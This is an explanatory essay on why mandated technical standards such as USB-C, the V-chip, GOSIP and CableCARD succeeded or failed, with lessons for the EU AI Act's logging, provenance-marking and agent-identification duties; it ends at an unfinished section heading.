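# Why some mandated technical standards stick, and what that predicts for AI logging, provenance marking and agent identification

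## Mandated technical standards and the three AI duties

A technical standard is an exact specification for a product or process, such as the thickness of a bank card, the pitch of a screw thread, or the messages two computers exchange to open a connection. Engineers and companies write most standards, and following them is usually voluntary. Sometimes, though, a government orders an industry to use a particular standard. These orders have had very different results. Phone makers selling in the European Union moved to the USB-C charging port, and aircraft owners fitted transmitters that broadcast a plane's position. American cable companies technically complied with the rule on CableCARD, a plug-in module that let customers use set-top boxes from any shop, but few customers used one. US federal agencies largely went on buying other equipment after the government told them to buy networks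 built on OSI, an international family of communication protocols.

Governments now impose similar requirements on artificial intelligence. Three of them concern the record an AI system keeps of its own operation, the marks that show a picture or text came from a machine, and the signals an AI agent uses to identify itself. The older cases suggest asking, for each requirement, how easily an outsider can check whether a company has complied and how much complying costs the company. Both answers depend heavily on the kind of standard the government has imposed.

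### What makes a standard mandatory

*Standards in the International Telecommunications Regime* (Werle, 2001) defines standards as technical rules that people are expected to follow, covering a product's key attributes or how people produce, operate or use a technology. Some of these rules fix a design, such as the shape of a socket. Others set a level of performance, such as the most heat a device may give off, and let the maker choose how to meet it.

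Technical standards usually have no legal force. A standard becomes legally binding only when a statute or regulation takes it as its technical basis, as Büthe and Mattli (2010) explain in *Standards for global markets*. Governments seldom need to write the specification themselves. Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, account for about 80 percent of international product standards, and World Trade Organization rules oblige member states to base their technical laws on international standards where they can.

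A mandated technical standard is a specification that a law, a regulator or a government buyer requires others to use. The source of the compulsion affects its reach. A statute such as the EU's USB-C law binds everyone who sells the product. A regulator's rule, such as the US aviation authority's rule on position broadcasts, binds the people and firms under that regulator's supervision. A purchasing condition binds only the firms that want the government's order, and it works only if the officials who place orders insist on it. (ISO and the World Trade Organization keep the word "standard" for voluntary rules and call mandatory ones "technical regulations", so in their vocabulary a mandatory standard is a contradiction. Most other people use the word for both.)

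EU product law often states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards" written by European standards bodies. A company that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it has met the law. A company may instead prove in some other way that its product achieves the result. The EU's AI Act of 2024 works like this for its strictest rules, and so does *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and which most people call the Digital Omnibus on AI. An AI company must therefore meet the duty but is formally free not to follow the standard that explains it. In practice, a company without a finished standard has to guess what the duty demands.

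### Interoperability

Many standards exist to secure interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together without modification. Büthe and Mattli illustrate its absence with the fire that destroyed much of Baltimore's historic centre in the early twentieth century. Fire companies came from Philadelphia, Washington and New York but mostly stood by, because their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Each city had its own standard, and there was no national one.

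A company can want compatibility with its suppliers but fear compatibility with its rivals, which is one reason a dominant firm may resist a common plug that everybody else would like. *Institutional aspects of standardization* (Werle, 2000) distinguishes two relations that a common standard creates. A 35 mm film and a 35 mm camera are complements. Each is useless without the other, so both makers want them to fit. Two word processors that run on the same operating system are substitutes, and the common standard makes it easier for a customer to switch from one to the other.

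### Coordination standards and regulatory standards

The size of a bank card is a coordination standard, which each party wants to use because others use it. A bank that issued cards of an odd size would mostly hurt its own customers, whose cards would jam in machines. A limit on car exhaust is a regulatory standard, which benefits mainly people other than the party that pays to apply it. For example, a driver pays for a filter that makes the air cleaner for everyone on the street.

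Political scientists describe the difference with two simple games. In the first, two phone makers each prefer their own plug. Suppose, for illustration, that if both use plug A, the first earns 3 and the second earns 2. If both use plug B, the earnings are reversed, and if they use different plugs, both earn nothing. The makers disagree about which plug to choose, but once a law or a committee has settled on A, the second maker's earnings would fall from 2 to 0 if it alone switched to B, so nobody has to watch it. Game theorists call this pattern the "battle of the sexes", and Werle found it typical of conflicts over compatibility.

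The exhaust filter works differently. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 drivers, a filter costs its owner $300 a year and spares every driver, including the owner, $1 a year of harm. If everyone fits one, each driver gains $1,000 and pays $300, ending up $700 better off. But whatever the others do, any single driver saves $299 by leaving the filter off. Each driver reasons the same way, so nobody fits a filter, although they would all prefer that everyone did. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and announcing a standard does not solve it. Someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by inspecting cars and fining owners who have no filter.

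Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that scholars of international cooperation had wrongly come to treat the prisoners' dilemma as the model for every cooperation problem, and showed that coordination problems have very different properties. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, applied this contrast to standards. They distinguished ordinary externalities (costs or benefits to people outside a transaction, such as exhaust fumes) from network externalities, the gain each user of a network gets when others join. Pollution has the structure of a prisoners' dilemma, while networks have the structure of a coordination game. Holznagel and Werle (2004), in *Sectors and Strategies of Global Communications Regulation*, concluded that solutions to coordination problems tend to enforce themselves, whereas regulation needs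 the backing of a political authority.

In *Promoting legitimacy in technical standardization*, Werle and Iversen (2006) treat regulatory standards as mandatory and coordination standards as voluntary, and argue that both need some democratic legitimacy. The pairing is only a tendency, because a legislature can make a coordination standard compulsory, as the EU did with USB-C. Such a mandate needs much less policing than most. Trouble is likely when nobody enforces a regulatory standard.

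Holznagel and Werle warn that real measures often blend coordination and regulation. A standard that would be self-enforcing once adopted may also fail to get started. In 2004 they described the stalled move to IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing protocol that almost everyone agreed was necessary. Equipment makers waited for users to have the new addresses, users waited for good products, and those products depended on the equipment. Holznagel and Werle also describe a switch that succeeded, in which the US Defense Department in 1982 ordered the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, to adopt the protocol suite TCP/IP. But the department owned and governed that network outright, and no government has that position over the AI industry. Werle observes that a coordination problem can turn into a prisoners' dilemma when one side stands to gain much more than the other from its preferred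 standard.

The drivers' town is, if anything, a mild case. Every driver breathes the air, so a majority would vote for the filter rule. Where all the benefit goes to outsiders, as when factories pollute a river that only towns downstream drink from, the regulated parties would reject the rule even as a group. An industry body can enforce a rule that leaves its members better off if all of them comply, but it has little reason to enforce a duty that benefits none of them.

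### The three AI duties

The EU's AI Act contains a version of all three duties and assigns most of the work to the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

**Event logs.** An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did. The Act requires providers to build high-risk systems to generate these logs, and requires both providers and deployers to retain the logs they control. High-risk systems are those the Act lists by use, such as tools for sorting job applicants, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The logs mainly benefit people outside the company, such as accident investigators, regulators and applicants who suspect unfair treatment. Providers also benefit, because their engineers use logs to find faults. But engineers can choose which logs to keep for that purpose, and if the provider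 keeps a complete record, a claimant's lawyer can ask to see it.

**Provenance marks.** A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign of how content was made, either a watermark inside the content or signed metadata attached to it. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with the lower figure applying to smaller companies. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, a performance requirement that leaves much room for argument. They help readers and viewers know what they are looking at, but providers may lose by them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act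 Newsletter #109*, reports a point by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that engagement with media falls significantly once people know a machine made it.

**Agent identification.** An AI agent is software that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, for example by booking a flight or answering a customer's call. Agent identification means that the agent signals to the people or services it deals with that it is an AI agent, and who operates it. EU law covers only part of this. Uuk reports that, according to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, agents are not a separate category under the Act, and the transparency rules apply to them when they are meant to interact with people or when they generate content. The provider must then design the agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act has no general duty for an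 agent to announce itself to a website or name its operator. The signal benefits the person talking to the agent, but the operator would often rather omit it, since people may hang up on a machine and a website that recognises an agent can turn it away.

All three duties, then, are mainly regulatory standards, though each contains a coordination standard. Detection tools work better if every provider's marks follow a common format, and investigators would like logs they can read without a guide from each vendor. Companies may well agree on such formats voluntarily. But choosing a format is separate from deciding whether to emit the signal at all, and emitting it is what burdens the company. USB-C succeeded at a task closer to choosing a format, so its success alone is weak evidence about whether companies will keep full logs or leave marks in place.

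The same caution applies to AI proposals that reason from the history of networks. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI governance from cases that include the 1865 telegraph convention and the victory of TCP/IP over OSI. Both were largely coordination problems, in which the participants wanted a working network and argued about the terms. The study's lesson that applies best to logs, marks and agents is that trust should rest on verification, because arrangements that rely on goodwill fail when interests diverge, as they do from the start with a regulatory standard.

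### The timetable in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the EU AI Act's remaining rules were due to apply. It postponed the logging duty by 16 months for systems that are high-risk by use and by 12 months for those in regulated products. It gave existing content generators four more months to comply and did not change the date for the agents' duty to inform people. As of 5 December 2026, the amended Act set the following dates.

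| Duty | Systems it covers | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs | High-risk by use (Annex III of the Act) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Pending |
| Event logs | High-risk as part of regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Pending |
| Provenance marks | Generators new to the market from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | In force |
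| Provenance marks | Generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | In force for three days |
| Telling people they face an AI | Systems meant to interact with people, agents included | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | In force |

Lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk rules because the standards, the official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were all behind schedule. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), applying the rules anyway would have raised costs significantly. Content generators received their four months so that they could adapt without disrupting the market.

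The later dates also cover fewer systems than they seem to. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules begin to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and until then the provider may keep selling new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A company that ships an early version in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design can otherwise lawfully sell it for years without the logging function. This would be difficult for most AI products because they are updated often, but perhaps less so for software embedded in a machine with a long service life.

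The new dates are also fixed in the text. They will arrive whether or not the standards are ready.

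## Deciding what counts as following a standard

Anyone who wants to judge a mandate, or forecast how it will fare, first has to decide what to measure. Suppose a city orders landlords to fit smoke alarms. One inspector looks for an alarm on the ceiling and finds one in nearly every flat. Another presses the test button and finds that half the alarms have no battery. Both reports are accurate, but they support opposite conclusions about whether landlords follow the rule.

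Five levels cover most cases.

| Level | Question | Smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | Did someone buy or install the required thing? | There is an alarm on the ceiling |
| Switched on | Is it active? | The alarm has a battery |
| Working | Does it do what the specification requires? | It sounds when there is smoke |
| Used | Do the intended people make use of it? | Tenants hear it and leave |
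| Effective | Does it produce the result lawmakers wanted? | Fewer people die in fires |

Laws usually require only that a technology be "installed" or "working", because companies can control those things and inspectors can check them. A company that meets the legal wording is in formal compliance. Effective compliance means that the intended result has followed too, and a mandate can fail at any step between the two.

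### The V-chip

The V-chip is a circuit in a television that reads the rating broadcasters send with each programme and blocks anything above the limit a parent has chosen. Congress mandated the chip in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, required it in every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more from January 2000.

Manufacturers complied, so the mandate succeeded almost completely at the "installed" level. But the sets shipped with blocking turned off. To turn it on, a parent had to know the chip existed, find the right menu, pick the ratings to block and set a code.

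The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy charity, surveyed 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17 for *Parents and the V-Chip 2001* and found that 40 percent owned a television with the chip. Of those owners, 47 percent knew they had it, and 36 percent of those who knew had ever used it. Together, these shares imply that about 7 percent of all parents had ever used the chip.

Kaiser surveyed parents again, 1,001 of them, for *Parents, Media and Public Policy* (2004). Fifteen percent had used the chip, and another 20 percent knew they had one but had not used it. A further 39 percent had bought a new set since January 2000 but did not think it contained a chip, and a few of them may have been right, since the rule exempted small screens. The remaining 26 percent had not bought a new set. In Kaiser's 2007 survey of 1,008 parents, 16 percent had used the chip, about the same as in 2004.

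Low use of the chip was not necessarily a failure. Congress wanted to give parents a choice, and a parent who watches with the children or picks the programmes doesn't need a chip. More than half the parents in the 2001 survey said they had used the ratings to decide what their children could watch. But parents who owned the chip without knowing it had no choice in practice. In 2004, about six in ten parents who had used the chip called it very useful. The mandate broke down after the chips were installed, because many parents never switched them on, and better chips would not have helped much.

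### GOSIP

The US government's order to buy OSI networks failed in a more complicated way. In the 1980s computers from different makers often could not exchange data, and two families of protocols, TCP/IP and OSI, offered a remedy. The US Defense Department had funded the development of TCP/IP. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization designed OSI, with backing from computer makers, telephone companies and most Western governments. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, the committee handled a dispute between computer engineers and telephone engineers by including both sides' designs in the standard as options, which made it larger and more complex.

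Those options were a problem for buyers, because two products could both follow OSI and still not work together. In September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held the first meeting of a group of federal agencies to choose a common subset of the options, according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*. The government published the resulting Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) in August 1988.

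GOSIP became mandatory for federal purchases on 15 August 1990. The second version, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), required agencies acquiring network products to buy OSI capabilities "in addition to any other requirements", but set no rules on using them. Agencies did not have to "abandon their favorite computer networking products" and could go on buying other protocols "for the indefinite future". The Defense Department had once intended to go further. In a 1987 memo, an assistant secretary of defense planned to make OSI the department's sole mandatory protocol suite two years after GOSIP became a federal standard.

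Many people nevertheless believed that agencies had to switch to OSI in August 1990. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, and Kevin Mills, who worked at NIST, wrote *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills 1990) to correct them. They explained that the rule applied to new networks and major upgrades, but not to equipment already in place. An agency that added a few compatible devices to an old network did not have to convert the network. Each agency decided for itself whether GOSIP applied to a given purchase, and NIST had no power to enforce the rule. Even when GOSIP applied, the head of the agency could waive it if compliance would harm the agency's mission or impose a large cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset.

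An agency had to justify a waiver in writing, send a copy to NIST, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice. But an agency that decided the rule didn't apply needed no waiver, so it left none of these records.

The products were also scarce and unreliable. A conformance test is a fixed procedure that decides whether a product meets a standard. In April 1991, eight months after the mandate began, testing organisations were still developing the tests for the second version, and NIST told purchasing officers to make vendors substantiate their claims in the meantime. *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) Transition Strategy* (Laxen 1993), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, collected figures from the trade press and conference talks. The list of available GOSIP products had quadrupled in a year but still contained fewer than twenty. About half the products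 whose makers claimed compliance failed the tests. In 1992 the military's test centre had certified one product for the 1984 edition of OSI's electronic mail standard and none for the 1988 edition. Two products that passed might still not work together, and NIST did not require a test of that.

Evidence of what agencies did next comes partly from recollections. In a mailing-list discussion among people who had worked on early networks, Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, quoted a historical paper on the episode, according to which many administrators kept running TCP/IP and pointed out that the mandate covered only procurement. In reply, Malis (2022) recalled writing a plan to move a military network to OSI because the rules required one, and was sure that it "just went on a shelf". Ricker (2022) passed on a colleague's account that agencies short of time bought ordinary commercial products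 and, if challenged, called them an interim solution.

Some agencies bought OSI but used TCP/IP, and others may never have bought OSI at all. Nowicki (2022), formerly the TCP/IP specialist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, recalled hearing from Milo Medin, who ran a NASA network, that vendors only had to show they could supply OSI and customers did not have to buy it. The published rule did require the purchase, and Nowicki's memory is second-hand and three decades old. But Nowicki also remembered that Sun's income from OSI was trivial, while TCP/IP came free with its operating system. If other vendors had the same experience, the mandate was already failing at the "installed" stage.

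GOSIP was a coordination standard, the kind that should need little policing once everyone has adopted it, but TCP/IP was one too, and it had a head start. NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) cites a Commerce Department estimate that the world spent $1.2 billion on TCP/IP products in 1991 and $550 million on OSI products. A buyer who wanted to reach other people's computers had good reason to choose the suite most of them already ran. Laxen described a cycle in which agencies stayed with what they had because there were few GOSIP products, and vendors didn't develop GOSIP products because agencies weren't buying them. A rule that let agencies buy both suites could not break this cycle. NIST's advice in the same bulletin was still to buy OSI for new networks, with TCP/IP alongside where an agency needed it.

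The government then withdrew the mandate in stages. NIST set up a panel to review the policy in September 1993 because the use of TCP/IP and other protocols had kept growing in spite of GOSIP (Bradner, 1994, *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*). The panel concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. Medin sat on the panel, and his NASA slides, *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, summarise its philosophy as giving agencies more freedom but holding them accountable for "end effects, not check off items". In September 1994, Medin welcomed a draft that dropped the obligation to specify GOSIP and extended the standard to cover use as well as buying (*Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*). NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* (1995) ended the obligation in May 1995 and let agencies choose internet standards instead. It left out the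 draft's wording about use and again addressed only what agencies should do "when acquiring" products.

The first objective of GOSIP was to let computers from different manufacturers work together. By the mid-1990s they increasingly did, but through TCP/IP, and the mandate had little to do with it. Someone who measured only the result would have recorded a success at the "effective" level. Crediting a mandate with an effect requires asking what would have happened without it.

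### Multiplying the shares

When each share counts only the items that passed the previous level, multiplying the shares gives the overall share. For example, a hypothetical agency buys 1,000 computers under a rule like GOSIP.

| Level | Share of the previous group | Computers left |
|---|---|---|
| Installed: the required software came with the machine | 90% | 900 |
| Switched on: staff activated it | 50% | 450 |
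| Working: it exchanges data with other makers' machines | 80% | 360 |
| Used: employees send messages through it | 25% | 90 |
| Effective: the messages reach offices that employees could not reach before | 50% | 45 |

The rule achieves its purpose on only 4.5 percent of the machines (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.045), even though the lowest single share in the table is a quarter.

A government that polices purchases because they are easy to check may be working on the step with the least left to gain. If inspectors raised the first share from 90 to 100 percent, the final count would rise from 45 to 50. If managers instead persuaded half the employees, rather than a quarter, to send messages through the software, the count would rise to 90.

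Multiplying the shares goes wrong if they come from different groups, for instance if one survey covers purchases in a single year and another covers every machine the agency owns. It also depends on each computer contributing on its own, which is often not the case in networks. A message system that reaches a tenth of the staff may be worth far less than a tenth of one that reaches everybody.

### Choosing the denominator

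Every percentage in the table depends on its denominator. An agency official could truthfully report that 90 percent of purchases complied, or that 80 percent of active installations worked. If the agency also owned 9,000 older computers that the rule did not cover, the rule achieved its purpose on 45 of 10,000 machines, or 0.45 percent.

The 2004 Kaiser survey provides real numbers for the same exercise. The people counted in each row are the same 15 percent of parents who had used the V-chip.

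| Divided by | Share who had used the V-chip |
|---|---|
| All parents | 15% |
| Parents who had bought a new set since January 2000 | about 20% |
| Parents who knew they had the chip | about 43% |

The row with 43 percent is a fair measure of whether parents who know about the chip find it worth using. It is misleading as a measure of the mandate because it leaves out the people the mandate failed to reach. A manufacturer could have reported that 100 percent of its new large sets contained the chip.

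Exemptions change the denominator of a compliance rate less visibly. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 purchases, decides that the rule does not apply to 300, waives it for another 100 and complies on the remaining 600. It can report full compliance, although 40 percent of its purchases lack the required software. Under GOSIP, the buying agency made both decisions, so it could reduce the number of purchases its own compliance was measured against.

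The safest denominator is everything the rule was meant to improve, including items that lawmakers exempted and items that nobody reported. It should be chosen before anyone sees the results. This figure will often seem harsh on companies that did everything the law required. That is acceptable if the question is whether the mandate worked, and a separate figure for the items the law covered can show who is to blame.

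### The level for each AI duty

**Event logs** should be judged at "working", meaning that an outsider can take a past decision, such as the rejection of a job applicant, and reconstruct from the log what the system did. "Installed" is too weak a test, since a system can have a logging function and still record too little to be useful. Counting how often investigators use logs would mainly track how often things go wrong, because most logs go unread until there is an accident or a complaint. The denominator should be all high-risk systems in use, including those the EU's AI Act exempts because they were on the market before the rules began to apply. These exempt systems may be a large group in the early years.

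**Provenance marks** should be judged at "used". The provider's legal duty ends at "working", with a mark that software can detect. But the mark is meant for readers and viewers, and it helps them only if a platform, browser or other program reads it and displays a notice. If every file carried a mark but no program displayed a notice, the history of the V-chip would be repeated. The measure should be the share of synthetic pictures, recordings and texts people come across online, from any generator, that arrive with a notice the viewer can see. If that share is low, a second measurement at "working" can show whether providers left out the marks or platforms ignored them.

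**Agent identification** should also be judged at "working", meaning that the signal is true and arrives early enough to matter. "Used" adds little, because a person who hears at the start of a call that the caller is an AI has already used the information. A signal that names the wrong operator is switched on but not working. The denominator should be all sessions in which agents deal with people or services, which is hard to count because an agent that doesn't identify itself may pass for a human. A website that counts only the agents that identify themselves will always measure full compliance.

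## Working out whether compliance pays

A company can fully understand a technical mandate and still stop at the "installed" level or ignore the rule. Economists who study law enforcement treat this choice as weighing the cost of complying against the risk of getting caught.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break a law when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from obeying it, given the size of the punishment and the chance of suffering it. Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, surveyed the theory that grew out of this idea. For a company that has to meet a technical standard, it comes down to one inequality. The company complies when

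C < B + p × F

- C is the compliance cost, including lost revenue and legal exposure as well as engineering.
- B is the benefit the company itself gets from complying.
- p is the chance that an authority catches and penalises a company that doesn't comply.
- F is the penalty if that happens.

A company that complies spends C and gains B, so it ends up with B − C. A company that doesn't comply spends nothing, gains nothing and loses p × F on average. Compliance pays when B − C is greater than −(p × F), which rearranges into the inequality above.

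If B is larger than C, the company complies even when p is zero. This is usually the case for a coordination standard once most others have adopted it. For a regulatory standard, C is normally larger than B, so the company complies only if the expected penalty makes up the difference.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must add event logs. Engineering, storage and the risk of lawsuits based on the logs would cost it €600,000, and the logs would save its engineers €100,000 of work, so the net cost is €500,000. If the company expects a fine of €2 million when caught, compliance pays only if the chance of being caught exceeds 500,000 / 2,000,000, or 25 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the average penalty is €200,000, and the company is €300,000 better off without logs. At 40 percent, the average penalty is €800,000, and it is €300,000 better off with them.

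An authority may also order the company to build the logs it skipped. That raises the cost of getting caught from €2 million to €2.5 million and lowers the threshold to 20 percent.

The costs and the chance of detection must cover the same period. Suppose the €500,000 gap recurs every year and the company runs a 10 percent risk of detection each year. Over three years, the chance of at least one detection rises to about 27 percent, which makes the expected penalty about €540,000. That exceeds one year's savings, but by then the company has saved €1.5 million. A longer period helps the regulator only if the fine grows with the length of the violation.

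A regulator can make up for a lower p with a higher F. With a fine of €8 million, the threshold in the example drops from 25 to about 6 percent, and announcing a larger fine costs far less than hiring inspectors. Becker therefore favoured high fines and infrequent checks. This approach is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, and managers may ignore a large fine they have never seen anyone pay. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes social norms and people's imperfect knowledge of the odds and penalties among the extensions of the basic theory.

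The inequality leaves out several reasons why companies obey rules that don't pay. One is reputation, although it can be added to F. If exposure would also cost the software company €3 million in lost customers, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Habit is harder to quantify, since a large company may have a compliance department that works through every new rule without asking whether each one is worth it. Some managers also think that a company should obey the law. On the other hand, a small company that has never heard of a rule won't follow it at any value of p. So some companies will follow a rule even when breaking it is cheaper, but a forecast that nearly all of them will needs another reason.

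Companies also have a third option, cheap formal compliance. Suppose p is 30 percent for a company with no logs. Full compliance costs it €500,000 net, and ignoring the rule costs €600,000 on average, so the inequality predicts proper logs. But suppose a logging function that records almost nothing useful costs €50,000 and cuts p to 5 percent, because most inspectors check only that logs exist. The company then expects to lose only €150,000 (€50,000 plus 5 percent of €2 million), so it chooses the nearly useless logs. A fourth option is to stop selling the product where the rule applies.

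### Fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets three levels of maximum fine. The highest, €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, is for prohibited uses of AI. The lowest, €7.5 million or 1 percent, is for giving authorities incorrect information. The middle level, €15 million or 3 percent, is for breaking the rules on provenance marks, event logs and telling people they are dealing with an AI.

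Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, face the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. This spares them fines that would bankrupt them but also weakens the deterrent. The table uses the costs and benefits from the logging example and assumes the authority always imposes the maximum fine.

| Company | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed for compliance to pay |
|---|---|---|
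| Small or medium-sized, €10 million turnover | €300,000 | None is high enough |
| Small or medium-sized, €20 million turnover | €600,000 | 83% |
| Small or medium-sized, €50 million turnover | €1.5 million | 33% |
| Larger, €200 million turnover | €15 million | 3.3% |
| Larger, €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 0.17% |

A small company with a turnover below about €17 million could expect to save money by skipping the logs even if it were certain to be fined. Regulators could not impose the €2 million fine in the example on a small or medium-sized company with a turnover under €67 million.

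The table exaggerates the contrast in two ways. A company with a €10 billion turnover probably has many AI systems and spends far more than €600,000 on logging them. The fines in the table are also maximums, which are a poor guide to the typical fine because authorities must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and how large the company is.

Besides fining a company, authorities can order it to correct an AI system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal could cost a start-up with one product its whole income, many times the €300,000 in the top row. Whether the Act deters small companies depends largely on whether they believe an authority would order a withdrawal.

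For logs, none of this bites until the duty first applies in December 2027.

### Phone chargers

In 2009 a European who changed phones usually had to change chargers too. The European Commission counted about 30 types on the market and threatened to legislate. That June, ten companies, including Apple, Nokia and Samsung, signed a voluntary agreement to make phones that could charge from a common Micro-USB charger.

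The agreement let a company comply by making a Micro-USB adapter available instead of building the port into the phone. Apple kept its own 30-pin socket and sold an adapter for it. In 2012 it replaced that socket with Lightning, also its own, and sold an adapter for that too. Apple therefore complied for the cost of designing an accessory that its customers paid for.

Most other makers adopted Micro-USB ports and benefited directly, because the parts were cheap and buyers already had chargers at home. A study for the Commission found that in 2018 about half of the phones sold in the EU used Micro-USB, 29 percent used its successor USB-C and 21 percent used Lightning. The number of charger types had fallen from 30 to 3, and only one company had not switched to a USB port.

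Directive (EU) 2022/2380 ended the option of complying with an adapter. It requires a USB-C port on the device itself for phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other kinds of device sold in the EU from 28 December 2024, and for laptops from 28 April 2026. Devices that charge only wirelessly are exempt. Apple had argued that a mandatory connector would stifle innovation and turn millions of existing cables into waste. In October 2022 its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, repeated the company's objections but said that it would comply.

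The iPhone 15 went on sale with USB-C in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline, and Apple sold the same design worldwide. When the deadline came, Apple stopped selling its remaining Lightning models, the iPhone 14 and the iPhone SE, in its EU shops.

The inequality makes this outcome easy to explain. Apple gave up the licence fees it collected from makers of Lightning accessories and had to redesign the bottom of the phone. In return, its customers could use one cable for a phone, an iPad and a Mac. Anybody can see what kind of port a phone has, so p was close to 1, and the penalty was losing the right to sell iPhones in the EU. Apple's European segment, which also includes India, the Middle East and Africa, had sales of $94 billion in the 2023 financial year. Apple has never published its income from Lightning licences, but it can only have been a small part of the about $40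 billion that its wearables, home products and accessories brought in worldwide that year.

The market might have settled on USB-C without the EU directive. Android phone makers had moved from Micro-USB to USB-C on their own. Apple had put USB-C on a MacBook in 2015 and on the iPad Pro in 2018, and by late 2022 every current iPad had it except one older model that stayed on sale. Still, Apple kept Lightning on the iPhone for five years after the iPad Pro changed, and released the iPhone 14 with Lightning in September 2022, three months after EU negotiators agreed on the directive. Apple would probably have switched eventually, and the directive probably brought the date forward. Its effect on phones was therefore limited to one large company. It may have mattered more for cheap headphones and speakers, whose makers had less reason to abandon Micro-USB.

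The USB-C requirement was also unusually hard to satisfy in name only, because a phone maker can't easily fit a socket that passes inspection but doesn't charge the phone.

### CableCARD

American cable companies could comply only on paper, and had a strong motive to do so. In the 1990s, cable subscribers generally needed a set-top box to unscramble the channels, and rented it from the cable company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also mandated the V-chip, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to ensure that customers could buy boxes from independent manufacturers.

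The obstacle was the unscrambling circuit, which cable companies built into their boxes and did not want to share with outsiders. In 1998 the FCC ordered them to put it in a separate module. The industry responded with the CableCARD, which was about the size of a credit card and slid into a slot in a television or recorder. The cable company would supply the card, and the customer could buy the rest of the equipment anywhere.

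A customer who switched to their own equipment stopped paying the cable company rent, and the card brought the company almost nothing in return. In 2015 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal published a survey of pay-television companies, which found that about 99 percent of subscribers rented their boxes and that the average household paid $231 a year. The senators estimated the industry's total rental income at $19.5 billion a year. If one household in ten had switched, the industry would have lost almost $2 billion a year in rent, less whatever it saved on buying and repairing boxes.

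The cable companies supplied the cards, as the rules required, but customers often had to wait for a technician, who might arrive with a card that didn't work, or without one. The cards that the two industries had agreed on for retail sets also worked in only one direction, so a television with a CableCARD could not order a film from the cable company's video-on-demand service. Television makers soon dropped the slot from their sets, and digital recorders such as TiVo became the main retail use for the cards.

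The FCC had foreseen that cable companies would neglect a card they didn't use themselves, so from July 2007 it banned them from issuing new boxes with built-in unscrambling. The new boxes they rented out then needed CableCARDs too, which was meant to give the companies a reason to make sure the cards worked. In 2010 the FCC added rules that let customers install cards themselves and required companies to list the card's price separately.

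To comply with the ban, the companies put cards into millions of boxes at the factory and rented the boxes out as before. These cards came installed and matched to the equipment, so a company could make its own boxes work smoothly without improving anything for a customer with a TiVo. The industry's trade association said the requirement added about $56 to the cost of each box and had cost more than $1 billion in total.

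By the mid-2010s, the largest cable companies had issued about 600,000 cards for equipment that customers had bought, and more than 50 million in boxes that customers rented. Only a little over 1 percent of the cards served the law's purpose, which was to let customers use their own equipment.

Cable companies' reluctance is only part of the explanation. Renting was convenient, and many subscribers would not have paid several hundred dollars for a recorder however well the card worked. Satellite companies, which also rented out boxes, did not have to support the card, so manufacturers could not build one box for the whole market. Later, cheap streaming devices let people watch television without a cable box. But the cable companies' incentives all worked against the card, and the FCC's rules governed how they supplied it without reducing the money they would lose if it succeeded. Congress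 repealed the ban on built-in unscrambling in 2014, effective at the end of 2015, and the FCC dropped most of the remaining CableCARD rules in 2020.

The rented boxes also show that a company can spend heavily to comply only on paper. The billion dollars spent was about three weeks of the rental income that the senators estimated.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

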